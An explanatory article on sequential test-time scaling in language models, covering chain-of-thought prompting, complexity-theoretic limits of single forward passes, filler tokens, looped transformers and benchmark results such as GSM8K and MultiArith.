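# Sequential Test-Time Scaling: Step-by-Step Reasoning, Reflection and Revision in Language Models

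## How a language model spends computation on an answer

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Sequential test-time scaling is a family of methods for improving a model's answers by having it compute for longer on each question. The model does this by writing more, either working through a problem before it answers or going back over an answer and revising it. The older way to get better answers was to train a larger model on more data. Leading models now reason at length by default, and users can select the amount of reasoning from a menu.

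### One token at a time

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To produce each token, it runs its network once, which is called a forward pass. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) describes the procedure for the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. The network first turns each token of the text so far into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, and in each layer every position draws on the positions before it, a step known as attention. After the last layer, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. The software adds that token to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end.

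Developers fix the number of layers in a model when they design the network, and *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) calls this number the model's depth. Attention takes more computation as the text grows, but the pass that produces the answer to a hard sum goes through as many layers as the pass that produces the word "the". A model that must answer in one pass therefore cannot give a hard problem more computation than an easy one of the same length. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, thought this partly explained why the models of the day were bad at long addition.

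A language model can spend more computation on an answer by writing more tokens. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a problem that asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when it responded directly, but correctly answered 9 when it first wrote out the steps 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9.

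Count each word, number and sign as one token, and the direct reply is 5 tokens long and the stepwise reply 43. The 27 comes out of the fourth pass. The 9 first appears on the 37th, and by then the 3 left over from lunch is already in the text, where later passes can use it. In a network of 100 layers, the model would have gone through 400 layers in succession to reach its 27 and 3,700 to reach its 9. (Complexity theory makes the value of this extra depth exact, and the next section takes that up.)

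But extra passes are not enough by themselves. Wei and colleagues also prompted LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, to write a row of dots before answering, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. It scored about the same as it did with no steps. Writing the reasoning after the answer did not help either. So the extra passes apparently have to produce text that helps the model answer, at least in a model that hasn't been trained to use dots.

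### Longer chains and more attempts

Test-time compute is the computation used to answer a question rather than to train the model. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) adds the condition that test-time scaling leaves the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, unchanged.

There are two basic ways to spend more of it. Sequential scaling puts the computation into text that builds on earlier text, by a longer chain of reasoning or by revision. Parallel scaling puts it into independent attempts at the same question, followed by a vote or some other choice among them. What separates the two, as *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) defines them, is whether later computations depend on earlier ones. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models*, write the sequential case as

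n(t+1) = R(n(t), p),

where p is the problem, n(t) is the work so far, and R is whatever the model does next, such as adding a step or rewriting a draft. In the parallel case each attempt starts from p alone, and a separate rule turns the finished attempts into one answer. Some methods mix the two, for instance by branching into several partial solutions and dropping the poor ones early.

Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that this dependence leaves a single line of reasoning with no alternative to fall back on. If the model misreads the problem at the start, it can recover only by noticing and correcting the mistake later in the same line. If it makes ten separate attempts instead, it may misread the problem in three of them and the correct answer may still win the vote.

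Generating tokens also takes time. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) therefore counts tokens in two ways. Total tokens are all the tokens a method generates, and they measure the computation it uses. Sequential tokens are those that must be generated one after another, and they determine the minimum waiting time. For one chain of 8,000 tokens, both counts are 8,000. For eight independent attempts of 1,000 tokens each, the total is still 8,000, but the sequential count is only 1,000 because the attempts can run in parallel. If the attempts differ in length, the longest one sets the sequential count. At 100 tokens a second, the long chain takes 80 seconds and the eight parallel attempts take 10.

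The total number of tokens is only a rough guide to how much computation an answer takes. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) notes that a long chain needs much more computation than several short ones with the same total number of tokens, because attention has to cover a longer text. Providers still usually bill by the token. OpenRouter sells access to many companies' models, and its *Reasoning Tokens* documentation states that reasoning counts as output and costs the same. Some providers charge for reasoning that they do not show.

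Critiques and judgements cost money too. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted the cost of every model call in a test of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap reasoning model, on 60 hard mathematics problems. One answer cost 5.1 cents on average. An answer followed by a critique, and by a revision if the critique identified a fault, cost 9.6 cents. Three answers plus a call in which the model chose among them cost 17.6 cents.

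### Four ways to lengthen the work

The simplest way to get a longer chain is to prompt the model with an instruction to reason step by step or with a few worked examples like the apple problem. This doesn't require access to the model's weights.

A developer can also train the model to write a long chain of thought without being prompted to. Most reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes whatever led to correct answers more likely. Zhang and colleagues call the result internal scaling because the model itself determines when to stop.

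Even a model with this training may stop reasoning too soon, but software can make it continue. Budget forcing, the method of *s1* (2025), blocks the token that would end the reasoning. Adding "Wait" at that point, as in *Continually self-improving AI*, encourages the model to recheck what it has just written. The effort settings that companies now offer also control how long a model reasons, but less forcefully.

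Finally, the model can revise a complete answer by getting or writing a criticism of it and then producing a new version. The source of the criticism matters a great deal. In Reflexion, a method from 2023, the model receives outside feedback on its attempt, such as a failed test, and writes itself a note before trying again. In self-correction, the model relies only on its own assessment of the answer.

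STaR (2022) is a training method, though it is sometimes classed as sequential scaling. A model writes solutions to problems with known answers and is then trained on the solutions that reached the right answer. Agarwal and colleagues list STaR beside Reflexion as a kind of sequential scaling, and Zhang and colleagues cite it under both sequential scaling and fine-tuning, though only the second is correct. The two methods are easy to confuse because both involve trial and error over written reasoning. But STaR's trial and error happens during training and changes the model's weights, which improves the answers the model gives later. Reflexion works on the question at hand without changing the weights.

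### Scores and tests

Accuracy is the share of problems for which a system's final answer is correct. Pass@1 is the share that a model gets right in a single attempt, and researchers often estimate it by averaging over many attempts per problem. The two measure the same thing when a system submits its only attempt.

Coverage is more generous. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, define it as the fraction of problems that at least one of the generated attempts solves. Many papers write it as pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. If each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

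1 − (1 − p)^k,

and coverage is the average of this over all the problems. A model that solves a problem one time in five has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. Revisions are not independent, so the formula fails for them, but one can still count. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* credits a chain of revisions with coverage if any version along the way was right, and with accuracy only if the last one was.

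A correct attempt is of little use unless the system selects it. Yang and colleagues therefore split final accuracy into coverage multiplied by the chance that the system submits a correct attempt when it has one. The second factor can keep accuracy well below coverage. Hariri and colleagues drew 80 answers to each of 120 competition problems from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, an open model. Its single-attempt score was 75.6% and its coverage was 91.7%, but submitting the most common answer scored only 78.3%, a gain of less than 3 points out of a possible 16. Selection is easier when a program can check each answer, as with much computer code. Brown and colleagues found that gains in coverage then turn directly into gains in performance.

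Six tests come up again and again in this literature.

- GSM8K is a set of school-level mathematics word problems, much like the one about the apples.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a high-school competition with 30 problems a year across two papers. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.
- GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level questions in physics, biology and chemistry, each with four options to choose from.
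- HumanEval is a set of 164 short, handwritten programming problems. Tests run the model's code to see whether it works.
- SWE-Bench Pro, from Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, has 1,865 problems from 41 real software projects. The model has to change existing code until the project's tests pass, and the reference solutions average 107 lines over about four files.
- Terminal-Bench sets whole jobs at a computer's command line, such as configuring a system or training a model. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), and Yang and colleagues drew theirs from version 4.0.

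The form of a test affects which score makes sense. GPQA Diamond has four options per question, so blind guessing reaches 94% coverage after ten attempts, and high coverage there proves very little. On Terminal-Bench, commands change the machine they run on, so a model cannot discard a bad attempt and start again unless someone resets the machine.

### From scratchpads to effort settings

In 2021 Nye and colleagues trained transformers to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad". For 29 + 57, the model wrote out the column sums and the carried digit before giving 86. After training on numbers of up to eight digits, models with a scratchpad could solve some sums of nine and ten digits, while models without one failed completely. Larger models with a scratchpad solved more of these sums. The scratchpad also raised a trained model's accuracy at evaluating polynomials from 31.8% to 50.7%.

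Wei and colleagues showed the following year that a large enough model needs no special training for this. With eight worked examples in its prompt, Google's PaLM 540B beat the previous best result on GSM8K, set by a GPT-3 model fine-tuned for the task with a verifier to check its answers.

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied how much a model could improve on a hard prompt with a fixed amount of test-time compute. They found that the best way to use the compute depended on how hard the prompt was. Matching the method to the difficulty was more than four times as efficient as drawing many answers and keeping the best. With total computation held equal, a small model could outperform one 14 times its size, but only on problems that the small model already solved some of the time.

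OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and the full model that December. o1 was the first widely used model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1. It performed about as well as o1, and anyone could download its weights.

Reasoning length has since become an ordinary product setting. OpenAI's 2026 developer documentation lists effort levels from "none" to "max", but the available levels depend on the model, and GPT-6 Astra does not support "none". Anthropic sets Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 to medium effort by default, and most of its other models to high. These levels influence how many tokens a model uses but do not fix the number, and OpenAI's models use fewer on simple tasks at any level. The differences between levels can still be very large. When Hariri and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b,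 a small open model from OpenAI, on competition mathematics, 16% of its responses at high effort reached the limit of 81,920 tokens, while none did at low effort.

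## Why writing out steps lets a model solve deeper problems

Some problems take many steps that must happen in order, because each step needs the result of the last. Take a row of five cups, A B C D E, and a list of swaps. The task is to read the list and give the final order of the cups. If the first four swaps exchange the cups in places 1 and 3, then 2 and 5, then 3 and 4, then 1 and 2, the row changes like this:

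ABCDE → CBADE → CEADB → CEDAB → ECDAB

A model that writes down the row after every swap has little to compute in each forward pass. It only looks up the last row and the next swap and copies out a letter, so the 3,000th swap is no harder than the third. If it has to answer immediately, it must compute the combined effect of all the swaps in one pass, with a fixed number of layers.

### How far one pass can go

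One pass can handle many swaps because it doesn't have to take them one at a time. The first and second swaps together amount to a single rearrangement of the cups, and so do the third and fourth. A network can work out all these pairs simultaneously, then combine the pairs into fours, the fours into eights and so on. That takes 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. The number of rounds therefore grows very slowly with the number of swaps, but the number of layers is fixed.

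Is there a cleverer method that needs the same number of rounds for a list of any length? Complexity theorists study such questions using circuits, which are networks of simple gates such as AND and OR. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output, so depth measures how long a computation takes when every gate runs as soon as its inputs are ready.

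TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of some fixed depth can solve, however long the input is. Gates in these circuits can take any number of inputs, and some are majority gates, which check whether more than half of their inputs are on. In NC1, each gate takes at most two inputs, but the depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length, as it does when a network combines the swaps in pairs. Both classes limit circuit size to a polynomial in the input length n, such as n² or n³. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. Complexity theorists widely believe that NC1 also contains problems outside TC0, and the impossibility results for the cups and for arithmetic rely on this being true.

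*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) starts from an earlier proof that a single forward pass stays inside TC0. The proof covers transformers with logarithmic precision, meaning that the number of bits in each internal number is proportional to the logarithm of the text's length. The number of layers is fixed, and much of what each layer does is add up long lists of these numbers, which takes only a fixed depth of majority gates.

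Tracking five cups through a list of swaps is as hard as any problem in NC1. David Barrington proved in 1986 that every NC1 problem can be turned into a question about rearranging five objects. A fixed-depth circuit that could track the cups would therefore solve all of NC1, and TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. With only four cups, fixed-depth circuits are enough. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* uses these facts to show that, if TC0 is smaller than NC1, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track five cups in one pass through lists of every length, even if the network gets wider as the lists get longer. If the model writes out one step per swap, a fixed number of layers is enough.

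The theorem doesn't give the length at which a particular network must fail, and that length could be enormous. If each round of pairing took two layers, a network of 100 layers could complete 50 rounds, enough for about a quadrillion swaps. So the theorem doesn't rule out a large model tracking any list a user might paste in. It matters more for problems with no known shortcut like pairing, such as the circuit value problem, which is to compute a circuit's output from a description of its gates.

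### What more steps make possible

*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* found the same gap in two school mathematics tasks, evaluating an arithmetic expression with brackets and solving a set of linear equations. The calculations used remainders after division by a prime so that each number fit in one token. The paper proves that, if TC0 and NC1 differ, then for any fixed number of layers and any polynomial limit on width, there is a problem size at which no transformer with logarithmic precision within those limits can always give the answer directly. But a transformer of constant size can solve both tasks at any length if it writes out the working. Five layers are enough for the arithmetic and four for the equations.

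The written steps look like a pupil's working. For arithmetic, each line carries out one operation and copies down the rest of the expression. Answering directly is hard because of how the operations nest, rather than their number, since nesting limits how many can happen at once. Writing each result down and reading it back gives the transformer what the paper calls an effective depth, which grows in proportion to the length of the working.

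How much a chain of steps expands the range of problems a model can solve depends on how the chain's length grows with the input length, n. If the number of steps grows only as the logarithm of n, which means about ten steps for 1,000 tokens, the chain adds almost nothing. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer with so few steps can solve only problems that a computer could solve with a working memory that also grows as the logarithm of n. They could not identify any concrete problem where so few steps would help.

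*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* proves a tighter result, that a number of steps logarithmic in the input length doesn't let a transformer solve deeper problems. Suppose each step is a yes or a no. Ten steps allow only 1,024 different chains, so a circuit can try them all in parallel and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written. This adds only a fixed amount of depth, so the model could have done without the chain. The proof assumes that the network rounds after every operation and stores numbers in a fixed-point format with logarithmic precision. If the precision is constant, as with the 16-bit or 32-bit numbers in real models, the limit on what the transformer can solve is lower still. On long enough inputs, it can't tell whether a string contains an odd or an even number of ones, even with a logarithmic number of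 steps.

According to Merrill and Sabharwal, a linear number of steps, roughly one per input token, lets a transformer recognise every regular language. These are the problems that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve by reading the input once. Tracking the cups is an example with 120 states, one for each possible order. With a quadratic number of steps, a transformer can also tell whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links.

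With a polynomial number of steps, transformers solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Merrill and Sabharwal believe this was the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class, but they add that running a large model for that many steps is probably impractical. If the number of steps is unlimited, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

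These positive results rely on some idealised assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal assume saturated attention, in which each attention head spreads its weight equally over some positions and ignores the others. They also assume that a position can attend to earlier positions but not to itself, and that each layer can pick out part of its input before normalising it, a slight generalisation of the usual design. Their upper limits on what a chain can do do not depend on these assumptions.

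### Whether training finds the solution

A proof that some setting of the weights solves a problem does not show that training will find that setting. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* shows that T written steps can simulate any circuit of T gates. In its main construction, each token records the value of one gate, attention fetches that gate's two inputs, and the rest of the layer computes the result. But the designer has to build the circuit's wiring into the numbers that encode each token's position, and has to build a new network for each input length. Training on text is unlikely to produce anything like this. Merrill and Sabharwal likewise limit their claims to what transformers can express and do not address learning.

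The impossibility results apply to trained models, because they hold for every possible setting of the weights. However, they only rule out perfect accuracy on long enough inputs, so a model could still be right most of the time.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* trained small transformers to combine long sequences of rearrangements of five items. Models that had to answer directly were mostly about 20% accurate, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. Models that wrote down the current order as they went solved the task.

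To test whether the second group did better only because its training examples contained all the intermediate orders, the researchers trained a third group to predict those orders without writing them into the text, where later passes could use them. These models failed on the rearrangements too. They did fairly well at adding a list of numbers and taking the remainder after division by 7, which doesn't need serial depth, as long as the list wasn't too long.

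*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* reports similar results for its two mathematics tasks and for two classic programming exercises, including counting the edits needed to turn one string into another. Accuracy was mostly below 60% when models answered directly. Models trained on worked solutions learned the tasks and also handled longer inputs than they were trained on.

In both papers, people designed the steps and put them in the training examples. The experiments therefore show that training can find a stepwise solution when somebody supplies the steps, but not that a model will come up with useful steps by itself.

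### Mistakes along the chain

Each written step is another chance to make a mistake. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, the chance that all 100 steps of a chain are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the model catches and repairs half of its mistakes, the error rate per step falls to 0.5% and the chance rises to 0.995^100, or about 61%. Over 1,000 steps, the chance is about 0.004% without repairs and 0.7% with them. To get all 1,000 steps right half the time, a model can leave only about one mistake unrepaired in every 1,440 steps.

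This arithmetic assumes that each step is equally likely to go wrong whatever happened before it, and that one uncorrected mistake ruins the answer. The second assumption is almost exactly right for the cups. Two different rows stay different when the same swap is applied to both, so a wrong row stays wrong unless a second mistake happens to undo the first. In other tasks a mistake may do no harm, for instance if it occurs in an approach that the model later drops.

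Independence is less realistic, because mistakes tend to bunch together on hard problems. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on half of its problems and gets 98% of steps right on the other half. Its average accuracy per step is still 99%, but it would complete 57% of its 100-step chains without a mistake instead of 37%. But if a wrong line makes the next one more likely to be wrong, long chains will do worse after their first mistake than the simple calculation predicts.

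Whether writing out steps helps also depends on how well the model would do without them. With 100 swaps, a 37% chance of success is far better than a blind guess, which gives the right order one time in 120. But if the model could solve another problem in a single pass 60% of the time, writing out 100 steps at this error rate would lower its success rate to 37%.

### Extra passes without words

A chain of thought gives a model additional passes and a record of intermediate results. Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, add passes but record nothing, so they can show whether extra passes help on their own. Wei and colleagues tried dots in 2022 and found that they didn't help, and the theory explains why. When a model writes down a result, the result goes from the last layer of one pass to the first layer of the next, which can build on it. A dot carries no result back to the first layer.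 The network does compute at each dot's position, but layer 20 at the last dot can only use what earlier positions had computed by layer 19. A thousand dots therefore let the network compute more in parallel without lengthening the longest sequence of steps.

Filler tokens can still help, however. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) traces the idea to Goyal and colleagues, who introduced special pause tokens and found in 2024 that they could improve reasoning. It also cites Pfau and colleagues (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), and London and Kanade (2025) as suggesting that filler can widen the range of problems a transformer can express. This is consistent with the limit on serial depth, because a transformer can gain power from extra width while staying inside TC0.

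Later studies tried filler on existing models. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) added it to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and ARC, a set of science questions. Accuracy rose by up to 12 percentage points. Small models tended to gain from almost any filler. For one small model, SmolLM, full stops worked best on MMLU but line breaks worked best on ARC. Adding more than 64 padding tokens, which normally fill unused space, severely hurt the performance of every model but one.

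*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) used tasks with a hidden intermediate value, such as a fact that the model has to recall before it can use it, or the middle variable in a small system of equations. Filler between the question and the answer improved the accuracy of open models including DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, but filler before the question had no effect. This would be expected if the network uses the extra positions for computation, since a position can draw only on what precedes it. Filler also helped Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, with its usual reasoning suppressed. According to the paper, Greenblatt had found a similar effect in commercial models on harder tasks, where the gain varied smoothly with the amount of filler.

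The effect is fragile. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested 17 kinds of filler on the large open model Qwen3.5-397B, mainly on multiplying four-digit numbers with about 100 filler tokens. When the prompt contained ten worked examples, most kinds of filler made the model much worse. Part of the damage had little to do with multiplication, because a list of animal names led the model to stop answering in the short form the examples used. Without examples, the model scored 0% with or without filler. On a separate arithmetic task, filler made no difference.

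These results suggest that filler can help when a model is already close to solving a problem and needs a bit more computation. But filler is not a substitute for written steps, which add serial depth. In theory, those steps don't have to be in English, or even in words, as long as the tokens carry results forward. *Thinking Without Words* applies this idea by training a model to reason in abstract tokens that mean nothing to a human reader.

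### More depth inside each pass

A looped transformer adds serial depth another way, by running the same layers several times before producing a token. Each loop takes the previous loop's output as its input, so the depth grows without the model writing out intermediate steps.

Loops can go wrong in much the same way as written chains. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) found that noisy updates in later loops can overwrite correct deductions and undo a finished solution. Later loops have trouble removing a mistake once it appears. The paper's fix, InfiLoop, learns which earlier results to keep and how much of each new update to apply. With it, a model with only 7 million parameters solved 97.9% of a set of very hard sudoku puzzles and kept improving beyond 20,000 effective steps. This is strong evidence that serial depth can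 help without written text, at least for a small network trained on puzzles.

It is unclear how much looping the leading models do. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, discusses rumours that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a looped design. An introduction to a Chinese translation of that article, 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, reports a reply from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who said that the depth of computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, loops have added very little serial depth compared with written reasoning, because doubling the depth of a pass adds only as much as writing one more token.

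Models have nevertheless become better at solving problems without writing anything first. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this to perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. OpenAI found that base models, which have had only their initial training on text, reason better without written steps when their perplexity is lower. Some architecture changes also helped.

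draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence and also found a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and what the finished model can do without a chain. A correlation like this doesn't identify the cause, because lower perplexity usually comes with more parameters and more training. But together with Pachocki's figure it suggests that newer models get much more out of each pass without the pass becoming much deeper.

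A model that does more in each pass also needs a shorter chain. Raschka thinks stronger models need to write out less reasoning because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, according to 华尔街见闻. In the GPT-5.6 family, for example, Luna used 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance. In the cup example, suppose a model can take in four swaps at once and still write the correct row 99% of the time. It then needs 25 rows instead of 100 to follow 100 swaps, which raises its chance of finishing without a mistake from 37% to 78%.

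## Prompting a model to reason step by step

A prompt can lead a large language model to write out steps for a problem even if nobody trained it to solve the problem that way. Few-shot chain-of-thought prompting puts a few worked examples before the question. Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting adds only an instruction, such as "Let's think step by step." Both methods date from 2022 and produced large gains in the models of that time. Most current models write steps without being asked, so these prompts now matter much less.

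### Worked examples

Wei and colleagues wrote eight short word problems with solutions and placed them before each test question. In one of them, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The solution adds 32 and 42 to get 74, subtracts 35 to get 39, and ends with "The answer is 39." The model then answers the test question in the same style. When the test question was how many 6-inch pieces someone could cut from 4 feet of wire, PaLM 540B wrote that the wire was 4 × 12 = 48 inches long and correctly answered 48 / 6 = 8. The smaller PaLM 62B multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24.

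PaLM 540B solved 17.9% of GSM8K problems when the examples in its prompt gave only the final answers, and 56.9% when they included worked solutions. GPT-3's score rose from 15.6% to 46.9%. Each score comes from a single solution per question, without voting.

Small models did no better, or got worse, when prompted to reason step by step. The score of a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model fell from 4.0% to 2.4%, and the smaller models tended to write fluent steps that made no sense. Wei and colleagues concluded that the method only helps at around 100 billion parameters, although in their own results PaLM 62B tripled its score, from 9.6% to 29.9%.

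The gain also depended on how many steps a problem needed. On problems with a single operation, PaLM 540B scored 94.1% with or without worked solutions, and GPT-3 fell from 90.9% to 88.8% with them. On MultiArith, whose problems need several operations, PaLM rose from 42.2% to 94.7% and GPT-3 from 33.8% to 91.7%. PaLM's limited room to improve on the one-step problems doesn't fully explain the difference, because LaMDA 137B had room and gained only 3 points on them, compared with 37 on MultiArith.

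### Why the steps help

Worked solutions make the model write an equation, make it produce more tokens, and put relevant reasoning into the prompt. Wei and colleagues tested each of these effects separately. The table gives LaMDA 137B's accuracy on GSM8K and on two easier collections of word problems, ASDiv and MAWPS.

| What the model writes | GSM8K | ASDiv | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5% | 40.1% | 43.2% |
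| Equation, then answer | 5.4% | 45.9% | 50.1% |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4% | 39.4% | 41.3% |
| Answer, then steps | 6.1% | 38.6% | 43.6% |
| Steps, then answer | 14.3% | 46.6% | 57.9% |

Producing an equation is only part of how the steps help. The equation alone gave nearly all of the gain on ASDiv and about half on MAWPS, but none on GSM8K, where the wording is harder to turn into an equation. In one problem, a player scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a game and 25% more in the next 20. When LaMDA wrote only an equation, it wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25, which takes a quarter of the minutes instead of the points, and gave the result as 6. The expression equals 9, which is the right answer only by coincidence. When LaMDA wrote out the steps, it calculated 5 points for the second period and 9 in total.

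The dots didn't help on any of the three tests, so extra tokens alone don't explain LaMDA's gain.

In the fourth condition, the model reads the same worked reasoning in the prompt but has to give its own answer first. If the examples helped only by prompting the model to use relevant knowledge, this should have worked too. It didn't, so the answer must depend on the steps the model has just written. The effect is even larger on a task that asks for the last letters of a first name and a surname, where LaMDA scored 5.8% with answers only, 77.5% with steps before the answer and 0% with steps after it.

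The exact wording of the examples mattered less. Three people wrote solutions for the same eight problems, and LaMDA scored between 14.3% and 17.6% on GSM8K, depending on whose solutions it was given. It scored 11.1% with deliberately terse solutions, still well above the 6.5% it scored with examples that gave only the answers. Wording mattered more on other tasks. When the model had to say whether a coin was still heads up after several people may have flipped it, accuracy ranged from 71.4% to 99.6% depending on who wrote the solutions. Two researchers could not write a prompt that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote one that worked perfectly.

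The reasoning in the examples doesn't have to be valid. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) cites studies in which models reached correct answers after reading invalid solutions, as long as the prompt had a coherent structure. The examples seem mainly to show the model what kind of text to write, and the ability to solve the problem comes from its training.

### Checking the steps by hand

A model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, so Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's GSM8K solutions that ended in the right answer. According to their appendix, 49 had correct logic and arithmetic and one was right by luck, though the main text counts two as lucky. In the problem that LaMDA solved by luck, a third of 36 penguins go swimming and another third go into a cave. LaMDA calculated that each group had 12 penguins but did not subtract both groups from 36. It answered 12,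 which is also the number left behind.

"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" also examines 50 solutions with wrong answers. Of these, 23 were close to being right: four contained only an arithmetic slip, eight had a wrong number in an otherwise correct line, and eleven lacked a single step. The other 27 needed substantial rewriting, mostly because the model had misunderstood the question. Running the equations through a calculator raised LaMDA's GSM8K score from 14.3% to 17.8%.

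These results apply to questions with an open numerical answer, which are hard to get right by accident. On yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, bad reasoning leads to the right answer much more often.

### A bare instruction

If examples mostly show a model what form its answer should take, an instruction might do the same. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) tried this with a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. They started the model's answer with "Let's think step by step" and let it continue. They then added a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" after its reasoning and ran the model again to get the final number.

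On MultiArith, the model scored 17.7% without the instruction and 78.7% with it. Its GSM8K score rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. Prompting with eight worked examples reached 93.0% and 48.7%, so the instruction gave about four-fifths of the gain without anyone having to write a solution. The examples also had to suit the task, since worked answers to multiple-choice commonsense questions raised MultiArith accuracy only to 27.0%.

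Kojima and colleagues compared 16 phrases on MultiArith. "First," alone scored 77.3%, almost as much as the full "Let's think step by step", while "Let's think" scored 57.5%. "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" 15.5%, both close to the score with no added phrase. Evidently, a phrase helps only if it starts the model on a series of steps.

The instruction barely changed results on easy arithmetic. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. The model sometimes named several options when the test allowed only one. On arithmetic problems, it sometimes kept going after reaching the right answer and changed it to a wrong one.

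The apparent gain on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer, had more to do with the answer format. Accuracy rose from 12.7% to 54.8% with step-by-step prompting, but the model scored 54.3% without any reasoning when given the plainer phrase "The answer is".

### Which questions benefit

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) gathered 1,218 comparisons between step-by-step and direct answers from 110 conference papers. Step-by-step reasoning raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a network. The average gain was 12.3 points in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with step-by-step reasoning and 56.1 without it.

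Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. On MMLU, the test of general knowledge, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. But some models also improved on tests outside mathematics and formal logic, ten of them on StrategyQA and six on MuSR, which includes murder mysteries. Questions in both tests are designed to take several steps to answer, so the number of steps seems to matter as well as the subject.

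Sprague and colleagues tested whether step-by-step reasoning helps more with planning or with carrying out the plan. They had models write a plan first, which for GSM8K was a short Python program. The model then answered directly from the plan or worked through it step by step, or a Python interpreter ran the program. On many of the tests, most of the gain came from working through the plan in steps, and little came from having a plan. This fits the theory that a single pass has too little depth for long calculations. The interpreter did better still in most cases, so a model that can run code has less need to do arithmetic in words.

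Step-by-step reasoning can also make models perform worse. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) took six tasks from psychology at which people do worse when they put their thoughts into words. Models did clearly worse on three of them when they reasoned step by step.

In one task, the model saw 15 strings of letters made by a hidden set of rules and had to judge whether a new string followed them. GPT-4o scored 87.5% when it answered directly and 64.4% when it reasoned step by step (guessing would score 50%). The early reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7% on a subset where GPT-4o scored 94.0% answering directly. These are different models, so step-by-step reasoning may not explain all of the 36-point gap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about equally well with or without step-by-step reasoning.

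In the second task, models saw a face and had to pick out another photograph of the same person from five similar faces. All six models tested did worse when they reasoned step by step, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 51.2%. This is plausible because the faces all matched the same verbal description, so written reasoning could do little to tell them apart.

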